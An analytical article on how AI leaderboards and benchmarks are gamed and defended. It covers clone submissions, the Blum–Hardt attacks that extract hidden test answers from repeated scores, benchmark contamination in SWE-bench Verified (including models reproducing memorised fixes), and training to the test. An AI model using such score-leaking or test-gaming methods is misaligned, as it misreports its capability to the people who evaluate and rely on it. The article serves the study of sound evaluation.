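The correction lowers the developer's best score from 1,512 to 1,500, which is the score of the copy the developer ranked first. The other copies can't finish above that one, whatever they score. The developer has to choose which copy to rank first before the votes come in, when it can't know which will get a lucky score.

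This returns the chance of winning in the ten-developer example to 10 per cent. The developer with five copies can win only if the copy it ranked first outscores all nine rivals. These ten models are equally good and face equally good opponents, so each is equally likely to score highest among the ten.

Taking the lower score is essential, because averaging the scores would still reward a developer for a lucky second copy. Hays and colleagues compare their mechanism with one that researchers tried at ICML, a machine learning conference, where authors ranked their own papers. When review scores contradict an author's ranking, that method averages them. Averaging 1,500 and 1,512 would give both copies 1,506.

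The general guarantee is that, with enough models and votes per pair, a developer can gain only a tiny amount by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once, whatever rankings the developers submit. The limit on this gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes per pair, so quadrupling the votes halves it. Some gain remains possible because a clone still counts as a new competitor and shifts other models' scores.

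The proof gives no figure for how many votes are enough, so the evidence for a site of Arena's size comes from simulations. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, clones gained almost nothing on average, but a few models in the middle of crowded rankings rose by up to about two places.

The correction can also make the ranking more accurate, because developers know things about their models that the votes haven't yet shown. If developers rank their models correctly, the correction never increases the largest error in the scores. In the simulations, it often brought the final order closer to the true one by tens of swaps between neighbouring models. This advantage remained when developers made moderate mistakes, and disappeared only when the number of wrongly ordered pairs was about as large as the number of models.

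### Developers who misrank their own models

A developer can have a good reason to submit a false ranking of its own models. Suppose it has a closed model with no chance of first place overall, and a slightly worse open-weight model that could lead the open-weight ranking. The closed model scores 1,480 through bad luck, the open one scores 1,495, and a rival's open model scores 1,490. If the developer has ranked its models honestly, the correction lowers its open model to 1,480 and the rival leads the open-weight ranking. Ranking the open model first would have kept its score at 1,495. With enough votes this kind of bad luck becomes rare, but by then a developer would gain little from submitting clones even without the correction.

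A developer may also not know which of its models is better. If it ranks the worse one first by mistake, the correction keeps the better one down no matter how many votes come in.

One of the two variants that Hays and colleagues offer, the uncertainty-aware version, corrects scores only where two models' error ranges overlap. Once there are enough votes to separate the models, the ranking follows the votes instead of the developer's order, so it eventually becomes correct whatever developers submit. The error ranges have to contain the true scores of all models at once. If there is a 5 per cent chance that at least one range misses, the guarantee against clones weakens by up to 5 percentage points for a developer that cares about winning one ranking.

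The local version applies the correction separately within each published ranking. A closed model doesn't appear in the open-weight ranking, so its bad luck can't affect the open model there. The developer then does best by ranking its own models honestly, however many votes there are, provided it enters each model only once. But two models can appear in opposite orders in different rankings, which may confuse readers. The site also has to publish a separate ranking for each group that developers compete in, such as models below a certain price.

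Neither variant deals with copies that arrive one after another. A developer could enter a copy, see its score, then enter another and rank it above the first, repeating this until one scored well by luck. Arena adds new models nearly every week, and it could hardly forbid developers from ranking new models above old ones, since new models are often better.

### When private testing is harmless

You-Rank-We-Rank gives developers a good reason to test privately, because they need to know how their own models compare. Hays and colleagues argue that private testing is harmless if the published score uses only votes cast after release. Private votes then help the developer choose a model, but luck in the private test doesn't affect the public score.

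Private testing distorts the ranking when votes from the testing period count toward it. LMArena used to list a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. In September 2025, it introduced a preliminary label that stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes. The policy doesn't specify how many that is or require LMArena to discard the private votes.

If Arena keeps those votes, the error from luck shrinks only gradually as new votes arrive. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions, with 1,000 votes each, would start about 21 points too high. Its score would still be about 10 points too high after 1,000 new votes, and about 2 points too high after 9,000. The error is largest at launch, when a high rank probably brings the most publicity.

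Arena can exclude early votes from a model's score. In July 2026, according to its changelog, it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in four rankings using only votes cast from 1 July onwards, without explaining why.

Fresh votes correct the score only if raters are voting on the model that people can use, which is why the Llama 4 case needed a separate rule. Even with fresh votes, a developer keeps the prompts it collected during private tests. A developer that chooses among many different versions will also still tend to pick the one Arena's raters like best, which may not be best for other users.

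### Limits, publication and fees

A limit on versions is easier to explain than You-Rank-We-Rank, but it only reduces the gain from submitting several. The best of three equal versions still scores about 0.85 standard errors too high. In the ten-developer example, three copies raise the chance of first place to 25 per cent. *The Leaderboard Illusion* proposes a limit on how many versions a developer can test at the same time, so a developer could still test 27 in nine batches of three. A limit on the total would prevent this, but it would also restrict developers with many truly different models.

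Mandatory publication would show readers how many versions a developer tried, information that outside checks now lack. Someone who saw 27 similar entries could discount the best score. But the developer could still advertise only that score, and would still benefit from submitting clones. Developers might also stop testing early versions that could embarrass them. LMArena says it has always published results only for models available to the public. It could keep this policy and still publish the number of versions each developer tested and their average score.

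A fee for each entry would deter copies if it exceeded the value of the extra chance of winning that a copy brings. With ten equal developers, a second copy raises one developer's chance from 10 to about 18 per cent. If first place were worth $1 million, the fee would have to be about $82,000. Few university labs could pay that for even one entry, so the evaluator would probably have to accept each developer's first model for free. Even then, a fee high enough to deter a large company from entering copies could stop a small one from entering a second model that isn't a copy. Arena already earns money by selling evaluations to developers, and if it charged per entry, it would also earn money from every copy the fee failed to deter.

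## What to publish and what to keep secret

Arena's raters bring new questions with every vote, but most tests reuse a fixed set. Evaluators often hide that set, or at least the answers, so that developers can't train on it. A developer that tests many versions of a model still learns a little about the hidden material from each published score.

### How scores leak a hidden test

Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the evaluator reports exact scores. A developer submits a list of guesses and gets 52 right. It then changes the first answer and resubmits. If the score rises to 53, the new answer is right, and if it falls to 51, the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the developer can learn every answer in about 100 submissions without building a model.

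Rounding the scores would hide the effect of a single answer, but Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that gets around modest rounding:

1. Submit many random lists of answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50 per cent.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

With 4,000 questions, the kept lists are right about 50.6 per cent of the time on average. The majority vote combines these small advantages. After 1,000 random lists, it should score about 61 per cent, while the luckiest single list would score only about 52.6 per cent. The attacker would still do no better than chance on new questions.

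Blum and Hardt simulated this attack on the scoring system of Kaggle, a website that runs machine learning competitions. They used 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public ranking. The attack raised the public score well above 50 per cent, while accuracy on the other 8,000 answers stayed at chance.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the previous best. The table shows five submissions from one developer. The margin is one point, and the evaluator also rounds each new score to the nearest point.

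| Submission | Score on the hidden test | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 | 70 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 70 |
| 3 | 69.1 | 70 |
| 4 | 71.6 | 72 |
| 5 | 72.7 | 72 |

The developer can't tell that the second submission did better than the third, so it can't use that difference to work out the answers. The random-list attack also fails. Even with no margin, on average only seven or eight of 1,000 random lists would set a new record, so the attacker has only those to combine instead of about 500. Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to use only these record-setting lists, and the Ladder's score stayed within the range that luck alone would produce.

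The proof relies on the published score changing rarely. With a one-point margin, the score can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions the developer makes. The developer chooses each submission based on the scores it has seen, so limiting the possible sequences of scores also limits the possible submissions. The hidden test has to be accurate only for that limited set of submissions.

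If n is the number of hidden examples and k the number of submissions, the largest error in the published best score grows in proportion to

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

Under Kaggle's ordinary scoring, the attack can produce an error proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions would make that error ten times as large, but with 4,000 examples the same increase would raise the Ladder's bound by only about 11 per cent. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can push the worst-case error below about √(log(k)/n).

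The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes, though. With 4,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, even with the best choice of margin, the formula guarantees with 95 per cent confidence only that the published score is within about 22 percentage points of the truth. The attack does less damage than that, so the simulation is better evidence than the formula that the Ladder works on a test of this size.

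A second version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. If two submissions to a 100-question test disagree on 20 questions, the margin is about 4.5 points, so the new one must get at least five more questions right. Blum and Hardt ran this version on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition about photo quality. The top ten changed only slightly, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The Ladder therefore did little harm in this competition, but it also had little overfitting to prevent.

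### Limits of the Ladder

The margin hides real progress as well as noise. A developer who improves a model by 0.3 points at a time may see no change until the fourth improvement.

Extra accounts also weaken the protection, because each one gets its own series of scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports severe overfitting under the Ladder when the hidden test is small. Adding randomness improves the guarantee somewhat. With the version that *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) proposes, halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many examples instead of eight.

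The reusable holdout applies a similar idea to data analysis. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an algorithm called Thresholdout. An analyst asks how well a model performs, and the evaluator computes the result on both the training data and a hidden holdout set. If the two roughly agree, the evaluator returns the training result, which the analyst could have computed anyway. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the evaluator returns the holdout result with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the evaluator needs new data.

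The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single example can affect what the analyst sees. An analyst who can barely detect an example can't tailor a model to it. Doubling the number of holdout examples doubles the budget at the same level of protection. Chatbot evaluators don't usually have the developer's training data, but they could use public practice questions instead.

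A simpler defence is to keep a second hidden set of examples for the final result. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends judging contestants only on examples that have never contributed to a reported score. Kaggle already works this way, with a public ranking during the competition and a private one that decides the winners. This suits a competition with an end date, but a permanent ranking would need a new hidden set for each published result.

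### Overfitting in real competitions

Ordinary competitors seem to do much less damage than a determined developer could do with these attacks. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) also reports that teams' public rankings predicted their final rankings very well. A later review of the site, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), found that public and private scores generally move together, though with large gaps in some competitions.

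One explanation, which Blum and Hardt suggest, is that many people use the Ladder without knowing it. If they check the hidden score only to see whether a new version is clearly better than the last, they ignore the small differences that cause overfitting.

Kaggle's rules also give competitors little reason to inflate the public score, because the prize doesn't depend on it, though some may still do so to discourage rivals. With most AI rankings, the published score is the one developers advertise. The Kaggle results are therefore good evidence about accidental overfitting, but weaker evidence about overfitting when a developer can profit from the score.

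A small test is more vulnerable when many people use it for years. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates that they disclosed about 10,000 scores. That estimate may be low. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports 17,789 entries in the 2024 contest alone, though some may never have produced a score.

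Nobody seems to have measured how much those scores helped. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports drops of 10 to 20 per cent between public and private tasks, but only 13 of the 66 papers it reviewed gave both results. The public tasks also tended to be easier, so overfitting may explain only part of the drop. Such a drop mostly reflects exposure to the public tasks, not leakage through scores on the hidden ones.

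The organisers changed the arrangement anyway. The newer ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private tasks for scoring during a competition and another 120 private tasks for final results, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The semi-private tasks carry some risk of leaking because the organisers have sent them to commercial models over the internet.

### Why a published list narrows training

Secrecy can also change what developers work on. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an evaluator who wants models to be good at everything users need but has tests for only some of it. The paper assumes the developer may know about abilities the evaluator has missed.

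Suppose users care equally about coding, mathematics, translation and medical advice, but the evaluator can test only the first two. The developer divides its effort among the four, and its score on each is 100 times the square root of the share of effort it puts into it. Putting all its effort into one ability gives a score of 100, half gives 71 and a quarter gives 50.

| What the developer expects | Coding and mathematics | Translation and medical advice | Average over all four |
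|---|---|---|---|
| A published test of coding and mathematics | 71 each | 0 each | 35 |
| A random draw, with all four equally likely | 50 each | 50 each | 50 |
| A random draw, with coding and mathematics at 30% each and the others at 20% each | 59 each | 39 each | 49 |

The evaluator has the same two tests in every row. If it publishes the list, effort on translation and medical advice doesn't raise the developer's score. If it keeps the list secret and draws one test at random, a developer that thinks any of the four tasks might be tested will work on all of them. The published score then falls from 71 to 50, although users are better off.

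Truong and colleagues prove that whenever a published list leaves something out, the model that scores best on the list can fail to be the best for users. This is a worst-case result. The loss may be small if practice on a listed skill, such as coding, also improves an omitted one, such as translation.

The random draw affects what the developer does only through what the developer believes. If the developer correctly guesses that the evaluator has only two tests, it will go back to its behavior in the first row, even though the draw is still random. Under either rule, the developer puts no effort into an ability that neither side has thought of.

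The paper's bound expresses this dependence. The users' loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

4 × B × D

where B is the largest difference any two models could have on one task. D is the total variation distance between the developer's beliefs and what users need, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of percentages. In the last row of the table, the developer's beliefs are off by 5 points on each of the four abilities, so D is 10 per cent. The bound allows a loss of 40 points, but the actual loss is about 1. At a distance of 25 per cent, the bound is as large as any possible loss and no longer rules anything out. A tighter step in the proof would halve it, but it would still be far from the actual loss in this example.

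### Leakage over repeated rounds

A score based on one random task is very noisy, so an evaluator would rather draw several. But if the developer learns which tasks came up, it can gradually work out what the evaluator tests.

In the model, a developer starts with beliefs that match what users need and updates them after each round. If N tasks exist and the developer has seen m tasks so far, it gives a weight of m / (m + N) to what it has seen and the rest to its original beliefs. With 400 existing tasks, that weight reaches 20 per cent after 25 rounds if four tasks are revealed per round, and 71 per cent if 40 are. The upper limit on the users' loss grows in proportion to this weight.

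Drawing fewer tasks slows the leak but doesn't stop it. Replacing the questions with new ones of the same kind doesn't help either, because the developer is learning which abilities the evaluator tests. The evaluator also has to start testing the abilities it has been missing.

### User complaints as a source of new tasks

Truong and colleagues add a correction step before each round. The evaluator finds an ability that its test covers too little and shifts part of the test's weight to that ability and similar tasks. The correction rate is the share of weight shifted, so at a rate of 0.1, one-tenth of the test's weight moves.

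The evaluator can find these gaps through user complaints. In the paper's simplest version, a user tries a random task and is more likely to complain the further the model falls short on it. Neglected abilities therefore lead to more complaints, and the evaluator is more likely to add tasks that test them. If medical advice is twice as far below standard as translation, the evaluator is twice as likely to add medical advice tasks next as translation tasks.

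At a correction rate of 0.1, about 35 per cent of the original bias remains after ten rounds and about 10 per cent after 22. Some error never goes away, because each correction follows one complaint and may add too much weight in one place. Correction also makes the developer's knowledge go out of date, so at this rate its observations are never worth more than about ten rounds of tasks.

Real complaints are less reliable than this. People notice broken code quickly, but may never find out that a medical answer was wrong. Someone who gave up on a chatbot because it handled their language badly won't report further failures. Rival companies could also send complaints to steer the test towards their own strengths. An evaluator could reduce these problems by also sampling conversations from different groups of users, rather than relying only on reports.

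Adding tests also takes time. Truong and colleagues point out that HELM, Stanford University's public collection of tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year.

### How many tasks to reveal

To choose the number of tasks per round, k, Truong and colleagues add the noise in the score to the developer's ability to exploit what it has learned:

cost = σ² / k + k / (ρN + k)

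Here σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks, ρ is the correction rate and N is the number of tasks in existence. The cost is lowest at

k = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ)

With 400 tasks, a correction rate of 0.1 and a score deviation of 0.5, ρN is 40 and its square root is about 6.32. The best k is therefore 0.5 × 40 / (6.32 − 0.5), or about 3.4.

| Tasks per round | Noise | Leakage | Total cost |
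|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.024 | 0.274 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.153 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.091 | 0.153 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.225 |
| 40 | 0.006 | 0.500 | 0.506 |

The formula has an interior optimum only if ρN is greater than σ². If correction is slower, the developer will eventually learn the test anyway, so the evaluator may as well reveal as many tasks as it can to get a precise score.

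Three or four tasks would be far too few for most rankings. If a model passes half of a set of pass-or-fail questions, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and its average over 3.4 such questions would typically be off by 27 percentage points. Cutting that error to 5 points takes 100 questions, and the leakage term would then be 0.71. The formula gives equal weight to a unit of squared noise and a unit of leakage, but an evaluator who needs to separate close competitors would weight noise much more heavily. A "task" in the paper can also be a whole dataset, which would give a steadier score but reveal more each time.

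### The MMLU-Pro simulation

Truong and colleagues tested their model on data from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They took the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions and used a statistical model to describe each question by eight underlying skills. They then simulated an evaluator who knew only four of the skills and could use 90 of 400 tasks.

When the evaluator published its tasks, users' benefit stayed limited, however many it published. With a random draw, a developer that knew all eight skills and had enough data came close to the best possible result for users. Over 200 rounds without correction, the developer's training drifted steadily further from what users needed, and it drifted faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With correction, the drift peaked and then shrank. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely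 updated the test, which Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do by default.

The formula for k did less well. With a correction rate of 0.1, it gave about 11.5 tasks per round, but the best number in the simulation was 34. With a rate of 0.01, it gave about 9.7, but the best number was 3. These runs used a score deviation of 1.41, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1. Truong and colleagues note that at the higher rate a wide range of values gave nearly the same cost. The formula was still off by a factor of about three in both cases, too low in the first and too high in the second, so it is at best a rough starting point.

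The simulation is semisynthetic. The questions and the skills behind them come from real answers, but the developer is a program that follows the theory's assumptions. The results show that the theory works when developers behave as assumed, but not whether real companies would respond to a secret test by training more broadly.

### Hidden weights in employment

Economists have studied a similar problem in paying workers. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer (2018) considered an employer who measures several kinds of performance but doesn't reveal how much each one counts towards pay. In the summary by Truong, Wang and colleagues (*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*), the employer announces two possible sets of weights and says it will choose between them at random, so the worker has to spread effort over more than one measure.

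Hiding how much each task counts toward pay can beat the best transparent scheme when the worker dislikes risk and knows better than the employer which kind of work comes easily. A worker who finds sales easier than customer service might neglect service if both counted equally. But if pay might depend mostly on service, a cautious worker will put some effort there too.

A worker who cared only about average pay would have less reason to hedge. The developer in *Strategic Evaluation* cares only about its average score, but in the four-ability example it still spreads its effort because the first improvements to each ability are the easiest. A company that needs a good score for one important product launch may be more like Ederer, Holden and Meyer's cautious worker, which would strengthen the case for a random draw.

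### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

The practical case for secrecy is stronger when the questions and answers are already on the internet. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model gets a bug description and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced in February that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to stop too.

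OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models for signs that they had seen the problems before. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce original fixes or details of the problem text for at least some tasks. Developers train on public code, so this could happen without anyone trying to cheat. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points the exposure had added to the models' scores.

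The company also audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed to solve. It found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. If none of those 82 problems could be solved without cheating, the highest legitimate score on the full set would be about 84 per cent. The best reported score was already 80.9 per cent.

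The leak and the faults made each other worse. A model that was trained on the original fix can reproduce the function name the test requires, so it can pass a problem that an equally capable model without that training would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included a detail from the software's release notes that was not in the problem description.

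OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, which showed fewer signs of leakage. Its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

These audits complicate the case for secrecy. The public answers leaked into training, but OpenAI could find the faulty tests only because it had access to the tasks. If SWE-Bench Pro had been entirely secret, only its makers could have discovered that nearly a third of the tasks didn't work. Developers would have had no way to tell whether a low score meant their model was bad at programming or the test was rejecting correct answers.

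### Public design with private content

In their paper on private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps a test's content private and makes its design public. The content includes the questions, the answers and the scoring rules. The design is what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, works roughly like this. Its organisers keep current questions secret but publish detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

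AI tests are harder to keep secret than exams, because the evaluator has to send every question to the model. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can record the questions. Once the test's design is public, a company could also easily prepare its model with similar questions, without seeing the real ones.

This proposal conflicts somewhat with the argument for random draws. If the public design lists exactly which abilities the test covers, the developer knows what it can ignore. An evaluator could avoid this by describing a broad purpose, such as everyday software work in many programming languages, and keeping the tasks and their weights secret. But the vaguer the description, the harder it is for outsiders to judge whether the test fulfils its purpose.

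The proposal also keeps too much secret. Truong and colleagues count the formula that combines individual results into a final score as content, which they would keep private. Outsiders found many of the weaknesses in Arena's ranking because they knew its formula and could test it on public votes. Those weaknesses would have been harder to find, and probably harder to fix, if the formula had been secret. An evaluator should normally publish its formula, since doing so reveals nothing about next month's questions. It can keep the task weights secret if it is using uncertainty about them to encourage broader training.

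A public design wouldn't have exposed the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified either, because the faults were in individual questions. An evaluator could publish questions after retiring them, as PeerBench proposes, so that outsiders can check them. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of each set before using it, so that outsiders can later confirm that the retired questions were the ones it used.

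With a correction rate of 0.1, an evaluator might retire and publish a tenth of its test questions each round, then write replacements in the areas where users had reported failures. Outsiders would find faults in the retired questions only after those questions had affected published scores, so the evaluator would need to recalculate old results. It would also have to pay for new questions each round. Independent reviewers could find some faults sooner if the evaluator trusted them with questions still in use.

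## Training a model for the test

Hiding test questions stops a developer from training on the answers. But the developer usually still knows what kind of questions to expect and can train its model on similar ones.

### Training on the questions and training on the task

When a developer trains a model on the test questions, a high score may show only that the model remembers them. Training on the test task means having the model practise on similar questions, as students do before an exam. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls training on the test questions wrongful but says that training on the test task is not malpractice. On a voting site such as Arena, the task is to please raters, so Meta was training on the test task when it tuned Llama 4 for Arena. Training directly on user approval is also training on the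 test task.

Careful developers check their training data for copied test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that most models have no public figures on such overlap.

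Training on the type of task a benchmark tests is even harder to detect. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to choose training documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. The researchers score a sample of 10 million documents, then train a classifier to find similar ones in the full collection. Even the best matches resemble the questions only moderately, so a search for copied questions would probably find little.

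This kind of practice may or may not be overfitting, since a model that practises multiple-choice medical questions might learn some medicine or just learn to answer with a single letter. Either way, it has an advantage on the test over a model that never practised. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that differences in such practice may explain why one family of models seems better than another.

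### Rewarding one task out of two

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 why rewarding a measured task can draw effort away from an unmeasured one. Their model is about an employer and a worker, but it also fits a developer whose benchmark covers only part of what users need.

Suppose a developer divides a fixed amount of effort between coding, which a benchmark measures, and medical advice, which no test measures. As in the four-ability example, the model's quality on each is 100 times the square root of the share of effort spent on it. Customers value both equally, so without the benchmark the developer would split its effort evenly. The benchmark adds to the reward for coding.

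| Reward for coding compared with medical advice | Effort on coding | Coding quality | Medical quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| Twice as large | 80% | 89 | 45 | 67 |
| Three times as large | 90% | 95 | 32 | 63 |

The benchmark measures coding correctly in every row, but users end up worse off as the reward grows.

In this example the reward can only do harm, because total effort is fixed. Holmström and Milgrom also let the worker choose how hard to work, so a reward can increase total effort as well as shift it between tasks. They found that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for tasks that compete with it for the worker's time. In some cases a fixed wage is best. They give the example of teachers, who might neglect creative thinking if their pay depended on pupils' test scores. The problem goes away if the tasks help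 each other, for instance if training on code also made a model better at medical reasoning.

Customers, investors and the press decide what a high rank is worth, so an evaluator mostly can't reduce that reward the way an employer can reduce a bonus that causes problems. It can only change what it measures and how it tests.

### When a score rewards real improvement

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2020), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked when a scoring rule can make real improvement the most rewarding use of effort. In their main example, a teacher grades students on an exam and on homework. Studying raises both scores, while cheating on the exam or copying homework raises only one.

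Suppose a developer can spend an hour on real improvement, which adds 3 points on each of two tests, or on a trick that adds 5 points on one test and nothing on the other. If only one test counts, a trick for that test raises the score more. If the final score is the average of the two, real improvement adds 3 points an hour and a trick for either test adds only 2.5.

If each trick added 7 points to its test instead, it would raise the average by 3.5 points, more than the 3 points from real improvement. Changing the weights wouldn't help, because the trick for the test given more weight would raise the average even more. Adding a third test would help if it needed its own trick, because each trick would then raise the average by only about 2.3 points, while real improvement would still raise it by 3.

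Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the evaluator needs nothing more complicated than a weighted sum of the results. If any rule under which better results never hurt can get people to spend their effort as the evaluator wants, some weighted sum can too. But the evaluator has to know roughly how much each kind of effort raises each score. Adding tests also doesn't help against a trick that works on all of them. If learning the multiple-choice format added 4 points to every test, it would beat real improvement under any weights.

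### A contest over rank

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models what happens when several developers can train their models for the same benchmark. Each model has an ability that the developers know and the evaluator doesn't. The evaluator announces how it will test the models, and the developers then choose at the same time how much effort to put into training for the benchmark. A model's score depends on its ability and this effort, and its developer's reward depends only on the model's rank.

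They make three assumptions about scores:

- With equal effort, the more able model scores higher.
- Each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before.
- A weaker model needs more effort than a stronger one to reach any given score, and this gap doesn't shrink as the target score rises.

The contest is stable if no developer gains by training its model just enough to pass the one above. For the model in rank r, this means

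cost of overtaking ≥ reward for rank r − 1 − reward for rank r

If this holds for every rank, there is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody trains for the benchmark and the ranking follows ability.

If this condition fails for even one rank, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium, in which each developer picks one definite level of effort. Suppose first place is worth $10 million and second place $4 million, and the weaker of two models could overtake the stronger with $2 million of training. If neither developer trains, the weaker one can spend $2 million to gain $6 million. The stronger then trains a little to regain first place, and the two outbid each other until catching up would cost the weaker developer more than $6 million. The weaker developer then does best to stop training altogether, which leaves the stronger with no reason to keep training. Once the stronger stops, the weaker can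 again profit by overtaking it.

The general proof starts from the bottom of the ranking. In an equilibrium, the scores would have to follow the order of ability. The developer in last place would get the last-place reward anyway, so it wouldn't train. The developer above it would then keep its place without training, so it wouldn't train either, and so on up to the top. The only possible equilibrium is therefore one in which nobody trains, but this isn't an equilibrium if any developer could profit by training to overtake another.

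Large differences in reward between neighbouring ranks make this failure more likely. (Two passages in the paper attribute this failure to small differences, which contradicts the theorem.) If only first place counts, the pressure is on developers near the top, and if customers consider the top ten, it is on those around tenth place. Overtaking a competitor also takes less effort when scores are close, which can happen on easy tests that nearly every leading model passes and on very hard ones that nearly all of them fail.

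The paper's abstract says that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium. This goes further than the theorem, because developers might still settle into choosing their effort at random. With two developers, the weaker model would then sometimes have to rank first. If it never did, neither developer would have a reason to train, and overtaking would be worthwhile again. So the result that any stable ranking puts the models in the right order doesn't extend to random strategies.

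The model also leaves out luck in the scores, repeated submissions and uncertainty about rivals, all of which matter on a real leaderboard.

### Tune-before-test

In the tune-before-test protocol, the evaluator gives every model the same extra training on the task before scoring it. Early training on a task improves a score the most, so the shared training removes much of the advantage of a developer that trained its model for the test in advance. It also makes further training less effective, so a developer needs more of it to overtake a competitor.

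Chen and colleagues describe the effect of training with a curve that, in simplified form, is

ln(right answers / wrong answers) = a + b × ln(1 + training steps)

where a is the model's starting level and b is how fast it learns. Suppose the weaker model starts 0.9 behind and learns at a rate of 0.3. The table shows how many more steps it needs to catch up with a stronger model that has had only the shared training.

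| Shared training steps | Extra steps if both learn equally fast | Extra steps if the stronger learns a third faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 19 |
| 100 | about 1,900 | about 9,300 |
| 1,000 | about 19,000 | about 200,000 |

If both models learn at the same speed, the extra work grows in proportion to the shared training. It grows much faster if the stronger model also learns faster, because every shared step then widens the gap between them.

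The evaluator only has to make overtaking require more training than it is worth. In one of their examples, overtaking would be worth 1,000 steps of training and would take about 14 without tune-before-test. They estimate that about four shared steps would deter it, but the stronger model in that example learns three times as fast as the weaker one.

### The Winogrande study

Chen and colleagues tested their assumptions on Winogrande, a benchmark in which a model uses common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. They trained five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from half a billion to 14 billion parameters, for up to 3,000 steps with eight examples per step. They then fitted a curve to each model's accuracy.

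Without shared training, 18 extra steps were enough for one of the models to overtake the next larger one. After 500 shared steps, the 7-billion-parameter model would have needed 5,890 extra steps to match the 14-billion-parameter one. After 3,000 shared steps, changing the order would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps.

The last figure comes from extending a fitted curve to about 128 times the length of the longest training run, so its precision means little. Training for that long would take about 3 million examples, but Winogrande has only about 44,000 questions, so a developer would have to repeat each one about 70 times or find new ones. Nobody has checked whether the curve would still hold. But the study does support the more modest claim that overtaking gets much harder after shared training.

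Chen and colleagues also use size as a proxy for ability and assume that all five models had about the same earlier practice. Their study therefore doesn't show whether shared training can cancel out unequal preparation, which is the main purpose of shared training. Each model was also roughly twice as large as the next, or more, while leading models from rival companies can be much closer in ability. If two models learn equally fast and the stronger one's lead is worth 20 per cent more training, the weaker needs only about 600 extra steps to catch up after 3,000 shared ones. Chen and colleagues found that their assumptions largely held on eight other benchmarks too, with a few anomalies. On some, such as HellaSwag, a smaller model could not catch up with a larger one at all.

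### Shared training on other models

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried the same protocol, under a slightly different name, on a wider range of models. They tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks. The benchmarks agreed much better on the order of the models after shared training, and Zhang and colleagues recommend making this training a standard part of testing. The agreement suggests that unequal preparation had distorted the original rankings, though it doesn't prove that the new order matches what users need.

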